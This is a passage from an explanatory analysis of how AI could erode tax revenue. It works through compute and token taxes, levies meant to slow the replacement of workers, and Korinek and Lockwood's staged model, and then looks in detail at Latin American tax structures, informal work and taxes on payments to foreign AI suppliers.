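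Suppose an AI service can do her job for $90,000, all of which the supplier spends on chips, electricity and other resources. The company saves $10,000 by switching, but the government loses $34,900 in tax. She was willing to do the work for $65,100, so without taxes the company would have kept her. Instead, society spends $90,000 of resources on work that it could have had for less.

A tax of a little over $10,000 on the AI service would make the company keep her. So would a cut in the tax on her wages. With that cut, the government wouldn't need to define a robot, but it would collect less revenue. The example exaggerates the bias in an AI-producing country, because the supplier's engineers pay income tax there. In an AI-using country, the engineers' income tax goes to another government.

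Georgieva's advice neither to favor nor to impede automation excessively could justify a tax that offsets this bias, but not a higher one. If the AI service cost $40,000, it would be cheaper than the employee even if neither were taxed, so a tax large enough to prevent the switch would waste resources.

Many critics expect taxes on AI to hold back innovation and growth. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that such a tax could slow innovation, reduce productivity gains and weaken American competitiveness. TechSpot reports that IMF staff were concerned in 2024 that countries with a special AI tax would fall behind others. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

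### The problem of definitions

To tax robots or AI, a tax office needs a unit it can count. "What counts as one robot?" asked a skeptic interviewed by Bloomberg Government, who thought tokens would be just as hard to identify. A factory arm is probably a robot, but it is harder to classify a spreadsheet that does the work of three bookkeepers, or an AI feature that arrives in an update to software a company already owns.

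Taxing lost jobs instead of machines would favor new firms over established ones. An established accounting firm that dismissed ten clerks would owe the tax, while a new competitor that used AI from its first day would have nobody to dismiss, owe nothing, and could undercut the older firm.

Casar answers that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. Those counts cover the tokens they sell, but a business can also download a model and run it on its own servers without buying any. Models also divide text differently, so two models can use different numbers of tokens for the same passage.

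Token prices also vary. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 5 percent to the price of a model that costs $20 per million, but 500 percent to one that costs 20 cents. Amodei's version avoids this problem by taxing revenue, though it would raise less if competition pushed prices down.

Some economists see no need for any of this. Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that he does not expect AI to displace workers in such numbers and so quickly that the country cannot cope, and sees no reason why a new way of generating income should stop governments from taxing income and consumption. That may be true of the United States, but AI-using countries have a further problem because some of the income arises abroad.

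### The Bangkok debate on slowing the replacement of workers

Taxes can also slow the replacement of workers by AI, and the October 2026 session in Bangkok considered whether governments should use them this way. According to Bangkokbiznews, this could soften the effect on employment but would delay the gains in productivity and wages. Brown urged all governments to start testing now how their finances would cope.

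Suppose an occupation has 1,000 clerks, and 50 of them retire or change jobs each year. If AI takes over 100 of the jobs a year for five years, employers lay off 250 people. If a tax halves the pace, the same 500 jobs disappear over ten years with no layoffs.

The slower pace delays savings. If AI saves companies $20,000 a year on each job, the delay costs them $25 million over the ten years, or $100,000 for each layoff avoided. That is reasonable if the average laid-off clerk would lose more than $100,000 in future earnings, but not if most would quickly find similar work. Delay costs an AI-using country less, because foreign suppliers may take much of the saving through their fees.

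A tax would also stop some replacements but not others. Suppose the accounting firm has to pay a levy equal to the $150,000 of labor tax that its government loses. If the AI fee is $200,000, the firm still saves $150,000 by switching, so it replaces its staff. If the fee is $400,000, switching would cost $550,000, which is more than the $500,000 the firm spends on staff, so it keeps them.

Whether the country benefits in the second case depends on what the staff would have done otherwise. If they would have found new jobs at the same pay, the levy costs the country the $100,000 that the firm would have saved. If they would have remained unemployed, keeping them in their jobs leaves the country $400,000 better off. No tax office can know this in advance for each firm, so a levy based on the average worker will sometimes be wrong.

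The Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson thinks a compute tax is worth considering as a way to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes new AI taxes. Korinek and Lockwood also cite research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which argues that when redistribution is costly, taxing technology that replaces workers can encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. To apply such a tax, a government would have to tell the two kinds of technology apart, but the same AI model can do both.

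### Who bears a tax on AI

Software has no income of its own, so people always bear a tax on it. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, Hebous and Klemm argue that AI-specific taxes are ill-suited for this reason and risk making the economy less efficient. If a clinic pays a 20 percent tax on AI that reads X-rays, market conditions determine whether its patients pay more, its staff get smaller raises, or the AI supplier accepts a lower price.

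Instead, Hebous and Klemm want governments to tax economic rents, address cross-border problems and protect equity without stifling innovation. A tax on rent gives a dominant AI company no reason to raise its price, but a tax on computing power makes every answer more expensive to produce, even for a struggling competitor that earns no rent.

Their argument is strong when a government wants revenue, but weaker when the government wants to slow the replacement of workers, because raising the price of AI is then the goal. An AI-using country also has few ways to tax rents that a foreign supplier earns, which is why Hebous and Klemm treat cross-border taxation as part of the solution.

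RAND's Price and Suresh suggest that the US government could consider regulation, special taxation or even nationalization if a few firms earn very large profits from AI that replaces labor. Only a country that hosts those firms has all three options.

### Taxing consumption first and autonomous AI later

Korinek and Lockwood agree that governments should tax rents, but they divide the future into two stages and expect the best mix of taxes to change as AI advances. Korinek serves unpaid on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which they say had no input into the analysis.

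In the first stage, AI does more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Higher taxes on wages cannot solve the revenue problem at this stage. In their model, the most that a government can raise from labor is:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labor share ÷ (1 + e × labor share)

Here e measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. If e is 0.5 and the labor share is 55 percent, a wage tax can raise at most 43 percent of output. That maximum falls to 26 percent if the labor share is 30 percent, and to less than 10 percent if it is 10 percent. To collect even these amounts, the government would have to tax wages at 78 to 95 percent.

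They therefore recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes, and they apply the same principle to AI. They would accept a token tax on a family's chatbot subscription or a charge on a robot cleaning service, because both are taxes on consumption. They would exempt AI that businesses buy, because taxing the computers or robots a business uses to produce something is a tax on investment, which would discourage companies from becoming more productive.

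This exemption is good economics but limits the revenue. Businesses buy most of the AI that replaces clerks and accountants, so a token tax of this kind would not apply to it. Taxing household subscriptions alone could not replace the lost wage tax, so the government would have to collect most of the money through general consumption taxes.

In the second stage, which is hypothetical, highly autonomous AI systems would own or control most capital and reinvest their earnings in data centers and power plants, so little of that money would become wages or household spending. A consumption tax would then raise little revenue, and a government would have to tax the AI's capital directly.

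Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose the AI capital is worth 1,000 and grows by 20 percent a year before tax. A 4 percent tax on the 1,200 gives people 48 in the first year and leaves 1,152 to grow. A 10 percent tax gives them 120 but leaves only 1,080. From about the sixteenth year on, the lower tax pays more each year, because it applies to much more capital.

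In the simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is around 4 percent. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best rate in an economy growing this fast is about 11 percent.

The model assumes a single government that can tax all the AI capital. An AI-using country could not do this, because the data centers and the companies that own them would be abroad. Even a tax well suited to the second stage would bring it no revenue unless other governments shared theirs.

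The imaginary country could instead buy shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public investment funds that own such shares, as a complement to taxes, and ITEP lists a public stake among the options for Congress. A country that owns shares can receive dividends even if the company has no permanent establishment there and no tax treaty applies. To receive 1.20 a year from a fund that pays out 4 percent, the imaginary country would have to invest 30, nearly a third of its annual income. It would also take on the risk Georgieva describes, that a fall in AI share prices would spread losses around the world. This could happen while its own workers were still losing their jobs.

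## What the warning means for Latin America

Latin American governments collect little of their tax from wages and much of it from consumption and company profits. If AI replaced the same share of taxed jobs everywhere, these governments would lose a smaller part of their revenue than most rich countries would. But they rely more on corporate tax, so they have more to lose if foreign AI companies take profits that local companies now earn.

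### What the IMF has said about the region

On 7 November, The Rio Times, an English-language newspaper that covers Brazil and its neighbors, explained the IMF's position to readers in the United States and Latin America. According to Mann, the IMF does not propose an AI tax but says tax systems must adapt because AI may shrink taxable income.

Georgieva's October blog largely supports this summary, though "must adapt" is firmer than her advice that governments should reexamine their medium-term plans. The newspaper made the link to Latin America. Her blog covers Asia and the Pacific and Sub-Saharan Africa but not Latin America, and it contains no advice on corporate tax rates. Any conclusion about Brazil or Mexico is therefore an inference from a warning addressed to the whole world.

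EFE's *FMI* (2026) reports that on 13 October, the day after Georgieva spoke of a tsunami, the IMF said AI had so far played no notable part in Latin America's economy. Yet the sector accounted for almost a third of the growth in world trade over the previous three years, according to the same report. Georgieva's blog helps explain the contrast, since it names the United States and the Asian countries that supply hardware as the main beneficiaries of the investment boom. Mexico is a partial exception because it assembles servers for American customers.

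This statement describes the past and doesn't predict that Latin America will escape the tax problem. It suggests that most of the region has gained little extra revenue from the boom and that any loss of wage tax is still ahead. MercoPress' *IMF’s Georgieva at APEC* (2026) reports that on 19 November Georgieva urged leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to "quickly prepare" their digital infrastructure, labor markets and workers for AI. Chile, Mexico and Peru are APEC members.

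### Where the region's tax revenue comes from

The average country in Latin America and the Caribbean collected 21.7 percent of GDP in taxes in 2024, compared with 34.1 percent in the OECD, according to *Revenue Statistics in Latin America and the Caribbean 2026* (2026), a report by the OECD, the UN's regional economic commission (ECLAC) and two other bodies. The two groups also tax different things. The table combines the report's figures with those in *Revenue Statistics in Latin America & the Caribbean 2026* by Nieto-Parra and Pick (2026), two OECD officials.

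| Source | Latin America and the Caribbean, 2024 (percent of tax revenue) | OECD, 2023 (percent of tax revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 28.9 | 20.5 |
| Other taxes on goods and services | 20.3 | 10.8 |
| Corporate income tax | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Social contributions | 15.9 | 25.5 |
| Personal income tax | 9.6 | 23.7 |

Personal income tax and social contributions together provide about a quarter of revenue in Latin America and the Caribbean and about half in the OECD. The difference is even larger relative to GDP. Personal income tax raises 2.1 percent of GDP in the region and 8.2 percent in the OECD, while corporate tax raises almost the same in both, at 3.6 and 3.8 percent.

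The regional average is unweighted, so Grenada counts as much as Brazil. The five largest economies differ considerably:

| Country | Tax revenue in 2024 (percent of GDP) | Largest source | Standard VAT rate (percent) | VAT revenue ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 33.7 | Goods and services | Several rates | Not calculated |
| Argentina | 27.6 | Goods and services | 21 | 0.47 |
| Chile | 20.5 | Goods and services | 19 | 0.70 |
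| Colombia | 19.9 | Goods and services | 19 | 0.36 |
| Mexico | 18.3 | Income and profits | 16 | 0.34 |

The VAT revenue ratio compares what a country collects with what it would collect if everyone paid the standard rate on all consumption. A low ratio points to exemptions, reduced rates or evasion.

Brazil collects almost as much tax relative to GDP as the average OECD country. Brazil and Argentina both get more than 15 percent of their revenue from social contributions, so they are the most exposed of the five countries to losing contributions if formal jobs disappear. Chilean employees pay most of their pension contributions into private accounts, and the OECD does not count those payments as tax. If AI replaced a clerk in Santiago, the treasury would lose little in contributions now but might have to top up her pension decades later.

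### A smaller direct loss and a larger corporate risk

Suppose AI eliminates a tenth of what governments collect from personal income tax and social contributions. The average country in the region would lose about 2.6 percent of its revenue, and the average OECD country 4.9 percent. If foreign AI suppliers also reduced the taxable profits of local companies by a tenth, the region would lose more than the OECD from that part:

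| Loss | Latin America and the Caribbean (percent of revenue) | OECD (percent of revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of personal income tax and social contributions | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| A tenth of corporate tax | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Total | 4.3 | 6.1 |

Local profits could shrink in this way if customers left a Bogotá accounting firm for an AI service in California, or if a multinational's local subsidiary paid its parent a larger fee for software. This loss makes up about 40 percent of the total in Latin America, compared with 20 percent in the OECD.

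Some of the region's corporate tax is safer than this suggests, because it comes from oil, gas and mining companies, whose customers an AI supplier cannot take. But revenue from these companies is unstable for other reasons. The OECD reports that Colombia's corporate tax receipts fell by 1.8 percent of GDP in 2024, after oil and coal prices fell and a court restored a deduction for royalties. That drop equaled about 8 percent of all the tax Colombia had collected the year before. A finance ministry could easily miss a slower loss to AI amid swings of this size.

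The region's governments also have less room to raise corporate tax rates. Colombia and Argentina charge up to 35 percent, Brazil 34 percent and Mexico 30 percent, well above the OECD average statutory rate of about 24 percent, including state and local taxes. Adding a point to a 35 percent rate increases the tax bill by a smaller proportion than adding a point to a 24 percent rate, and takes a larger share of the profit companies keep after tax. If companies responded as they did on average in the 16-country study, one more point would raise corporate tax revenue by about 1.6 percent in a country that charges 35 percent and 3.1 percent in one that charges 24 percent.

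To replace the 2.6 percent of revenue lost from wages, a government with the region's average tax mix would have to collect about 15 percent more corporate tax. If its corporate tax rate were 35 percent, it would have to raise the rate to nearly 48 percent. No government is likely to try this, so the claim that corporate tax can recover only part of the loss is reasonable for Latin America, even though the loss is smaller there.

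IMF researchers already thought in 2021 that the region relied too much on corporate tax, according to the Jamaica Observer's *IMF prescribes tax reform as antidote to government revenue gap in LAC* (2021). They recommended cutting some tax rates, and found that the structure of personal income tax disproportionately benefited rich households. The OECD and its partners now similarly advise the region to depend less on consumption taxes and corporate tax, and to make personal income tax more progressive.

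This advice creates a difficulty if AI replaces well-paid employees, because a country that collected more from salaries would rely more on the tax base that Georgieva expects to shrink. But the region's personal income tax falls mainly on wages because governments often give tax breaks for returns on capital. A country that removed those breaks could collect more personal income tax without relying more on wages.

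### Informal work

About half of the region's workers are informal, meaning they work without a registered contract or run a business that is not registered for tax. If AI replaces a bookkeeper who earns $6,000 a year in cash, the government loses only the VAT on what she no longer buys, because she was not paying income tax or social contributions.

Evasion is also much more common outside regular employment. The OECD reports that wage earners and pensioners in Costa Rica evaded 3.5 percent of the income tax they owed in 2018, while noncompliance on profit-making activities was 82.7 percent. A Mexican study found that tax losses relative to GDP were nearly five times as high for people with business income as for wage earners, and almost seven times as high for people with rental income.

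A government that collects little tax from informal workers loses little revenue when AI replaces them, but the formal employees who do pay are the accountants, bank staff and administrators whose work AI can most easily do. Governments also struggle to collect tax from business owners, who would gain from replacing these employees. If a firm in San José replaces its clerks with AI and hides most of its profit, raising the tax rate on profits will not make up for the tax the clerks used to pay.

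Informality also weakens the most hopeful answer to the warning, that displaced workers will find other jobs. In the imaginary country, revenue recovered if displaced workers earned 80 percent of their lost pay elsewhere, even with 3 of the 5 going to foreign suppliers. This assumed that the new pay was reported to the tax office. Suppose a clerk earning $12,000 a year, taxed at 30 percent, becomes an unregistered driver earning $9,600. She has replaced 80 percent of her income, but the government loses all $3,600 in tax on her pay and keeps only the VAT on her purchases.

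For the same reason, unemployment would be a poor measure of the damage to the budget. A country could lose a large part of its wage tax revenue with almost no increase in unemployment. The number of people paying social contributions would be a better measure.

### Exposed jobs and outsourced services

The International Labour Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2024 that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 percent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, but fully automate only 2 to 5 percent. They expected 8 to 14 percent of jobs to become more productive, but found that poor digital access would prevent nearly half of those jobs from benefiting. These shares are not directly comparable with the IMF's figure of 40 percent of jobs worldwide, because the two studies classify jobs differently.

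Automating a few percent of jobs can cost a country a larger share of its wage tax, depending on which jobs they are. If half of a country's workers were formal and AI fully automated 3 percent of its jobs, all of them formal, the country would lose 6 percent of its formal jobs. It would lose more than 6 percent of its wage tax if those jobs paid more than the average formal job.

Outsourced services pose a special risk to tax revenue. Companies in Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala and Mexico answer calls, process claims and keep accounts for customers in the United States. When a foreign customer replaces a Latin American supplier with AI, all of the savings arise abroad, whereas the accounting firm in earlier examples kept part of its savings from AI at home.

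Suppose a Colombian call center earns $1 million a year from an American bank. It pays $700,000 in wages, spends $200,000 on rent, electricity and other costs, and makes a profit of $100,000. At the tax rates used in the accounting firm example, the Colombian government collects $210,000 from the wages and $25,000 from the profit. If the bank replaces the call center with AI, the government loses all $235,000, or about 34 cents for each dollar of lost wages, compared with 15 cents in the accounting firm example.

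Some call centers operate in free-trade zones that exempt them from corporate tax, so the loss may be closer to $210,000. It could be smaller still if the staff find other formal jobs. But a tax on foreign AI services would not recover any of it, because the bank buys its AI in the United States, so nobody in Colombia makes a payment that the government could tax.

The possible gains are also large. A World Economic Forum study found that AI could raise productivity in Latin America by up to 3.2 percent a year (Levorato, 2026, *IA pode acelerar produtividade na América Latina*). In the imaginary country, growth of 3.3 percent made up for the revenue lost when the labor share fell from 55 to 50 percent, so about one year of such gains would restore it. But 3.2 percent is an upper limit, and Georgieva expects AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to world growth. AI has played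 no notable part in Latin America so far, so the region would have to adopt it unusually fast to do much better than the world as a whole.

### A region that uses more AI than it produces

Latin America's figures on AI use and investment fit the IMF's description of countries that use AI without developing it. The region accounted for about 14 percent of visits to AI services worldwide but received 1.12 percent of global AI investment, according to the 2025 Latin American AI index from ECLAC and Chile's national AI center. Its share of the world economy is about 6.6 percent. Visits are a rough measure of use, since a student who asks a free chatbot for help counts as much as a bank that automates a department.

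Latin America produces some AI. A Chilean center coordinates Latam-GPT, an open model designed around the region's languages and culture. If a Peruvian company adapted such a model and sold it to a Lima law firm, Peru would tax the company's profit and its engineers' wages, even if the model's developers earned no profit.

In September 2025 Brazil's government issued a provisional measure, known as Redata, that suspended federal taxes on data center equipment to attract data centers to the country. A foreign AI company that rents space in a Brazilian data center would bring in some tax on construction, electricity and the operator's profit. But the suspension reduces that revenue, and the profit on the AI itself would still mostly go abroad.

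### VAT on foreign digital services and Brazil's reform

Argentina and Colombia began charging VAT on digital services from foreign suppliers in 2018, Mexico and Chile in 2020, and Peru in 2024. The revenue comes mainly from households' subscriptions, since most businesses can reclaim the VAT.

Mexico's experience suggests that extending VAT to digital services raises modest amounts. The OECD reports that the extension lifted Mexico's VAT revenue ratio to 0.35 in 2020, but the ratio was 0.34 in 2024, among the lowest in the region. If Mexico reached the South American average of 0.60 without changing its 16 percent rate, it would collect about 70 percent more VAT from the same consumer spending. It would have to reduce evasion and tax many goods it now exempts or taxes at zero.

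Some of those exemptions protect poor households. Specialists cited in Semana's *Impuestos* (2026) say Latin American tax systems already place more of the burden on people with lower incomes. If a government replaced lost wage tax with VAT on food, clerks who had lost their jobs would pay part of the gap, unless the government returned some of the money to them.

Better administration may be easier to defend. Lawder reports that the *Fiscal Monitor* associates stronger tax administration with a gain of 1.7 percent of GDP. That equals almost 8 percent of the average country's tax revenue, nearly twice the 4.3 percent lost in the example above. A country would be unlikely to achieve the full gain, but half of it would cover most of the loss.

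Brazil's consumption tax reform, the largest change under way, is replacing five overlapping taxes with a dual VAT, which has a federal part and a part for states and municipalities. In 2026 companies are testing the system at a combined rate of 1 percent. The law schedules the federal part to replace two federal contributions in January 2027 and the state and municipal part to phase in from 2029 to 2033.

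Brazil's new VAT covers services from abroad and requires foreign suppliers to register. It protects the tax base as a whole by tying revenue more clearly to what residents consume than to how companies produce it. But it will collect less from AI that businesses buy, because it will give companies fuller credit for tax on their purchases. A Brazilian company that buys foreign AI currently pays a municipal services tax that it cannot reclaim, and that revenue will disappear.

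### Taxes on payments to foreign suppliers

The United States has income tax treaties in force with Mexico and Chile, but not with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia or Peru. Those four are therefore free to tax fees paid directly to American AI companies, and three of them have used that freedom in very different ways.

Brazil charges a 15 percent withholding tax on most fees for foreign services. The Brazilian customer usually also owes a 10 percent contribution, called CIDE, on technical services, and the tax authority counts cloud software as one of these. If the accounting firm were in Brazil, the government would collect $30,000 in withholding tax and $20,000 in CIDE on the firm's $200,000 AI fee. With the same corporate and labor tax rates as before, the government's net loss would fall from $75,000 to $30,000 after the firm deducted the CIDE.

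A gross-up clause would leave the government with about the same loss but make the firm pay all of the tax. The firm's total bill for the AI would rise to about $259,000, or 29 percent more than the supplier's price. Some firms would keep their staff instead, which would preserve wage tax but give up part of the productivity gain the region needs. These taxes address the IMF's concern about money going abroad more directly than any other measure in the region, but Brazilian companies may well be the ones that pay them.

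Peru requires businesses to withhold 30 percent from fees for foreign digital services that they use in the country. In principle, this lets Peru collect tax when a Lima law firm replaces two clerks with a subscription to a Californian AI service. But a small firm that subscribes by credit card cannot easily withhold 30 percent of the price, so it has to pay the tax on top of the full price. If it didn't pay, a tax inspector would have to examine its card statements to find out.

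In January 2024, Colombia introduced a tax on foreign companies with a significant economic presence there. It applies to companies that earn more than a few hundred thousand dollars a year from Colombian customers and either deal with at least 300,000 of them or let them see prices or pay in pesos. The customer's bank or card company withholds 10 percent of each payment, unless the foreign company chooses to file a return and pay 3 percent of its Colombian sales.

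At 3 percent, the tax on the $200,000 fee would be $6,000. A Colombian company taxed at 35 percent of its profit would pay the same amount if its profit margin were 8.6 percent. A foreign supplier with a higher margin would pay less than a local competitor with the same profit, and one with a lower margin would pay more. The tax lets Colombia collect from suppliers that have no office there, but it would recover only 8 percent of the government's $75,000 loss.

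The global minimum tax has helped one country in the wider region, Barbados, but not in the way AI-using countries need. Barbados replaced corporate tax rates of 1 to 5.5 percent with a rate of 9 percent to align with the minimum tax, and its corporate tax revenue rose by 3 percent of GDP in 2024. The OECD attributes the increase to the reform and to higher profits at multinationals. Barbados could tax those profits because multinationals record them there, which they do not do in countries where they only have customers.

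### Brazil's tax on dividends

In January 2026 Brazil ended three decades of tax-free dividends. Companies now withhold 10 percent when they pay a resident more than 50,000 reais (about $9,000) in dividends in a month, and they generally withhold 10 percent of dividends sent abroad. People who earn more than 600,000 reais a year also face a minimum tax of up to 10 percent.

This addresses the part of the warning about wages that turn into profits at home. After the accounting firm replaced its staff, it had $225,000 left to pay its owner. Brazil would collect $22,500 of that, whether the owner lived in São Paulo or Madrid, which would reduce the government's loss from $75,000 to $52,500. But if three resident partners split the money equally and each took $6,250 a month, they would stay below the monthly threshold. If they had no other income, they would also escape the minimum tax, and Brazil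 would collect nothing extra.

The same law exempts people who earn up to 5,000 reais a month from income tax. This helps low-paid workers, but it concentrates the remaining tax on better-paid employees, including many professionals whose work AI may take over. The exemption therefore slightly increases the risk that AI will reduce income tax revenue, a risk that the tax on dividends offsets.

An earlier Brazilian law, passed in 2023, taxes residents' income from foreign financial assets at a fixed rate and covers the profits of foreign companies they control. A Brazilian who owns shares in an American AI company therefore pays some tax in Brazil on the gains. The OECD credits this law with much of the rise in Brazil's income tax revenue in 2024, though part of the money came from one-off payments.

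### Digital levies and US pressure

Latin American governments have little room for new taxes aimed at technology companies. Four of them have promised the United States not to introduce discriminatory digital services taxes, and the others face President Trump's tariff threat. Brazilian legislators first proposed a special levy on large digital platforms in 2020, but it had not become law by the end of 2025. Mexico, which sends most of its exports to the United States, would risk losing far more than such a tax could raise.

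Colombia's tax covers sellers of goods as well as digital services, but it is vulnerable too because American companies pay much of it. VAT and dividend taxes are easier to defend because they apply equally to domestic and foreign companies, but this also makes them poor ways to tax the foreign supplier's profit.

In *La clave para una economía justa basada en la IA*, an opinion piece in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, Milin (2026) argues that global tax reform is the key to a fair AI economy. International rules would help most with the fees and profits that leave the region, and less with informal work, untaxed local profits or incomplete VAT, which governments can address themselves.

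Better estimates for the region may come from the Inter-American Development Bank. A $230,000 study will examine how AI could affect the region's revenue and whether current taxes encourage companies to automate too quickly, according to *Tax Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) from the Early Warning System, which tracks development bank projects. The study will also look for tax policies that work under several assumptions about AI, and for incentives for companies to use AI alongside workers instead of replacing them.
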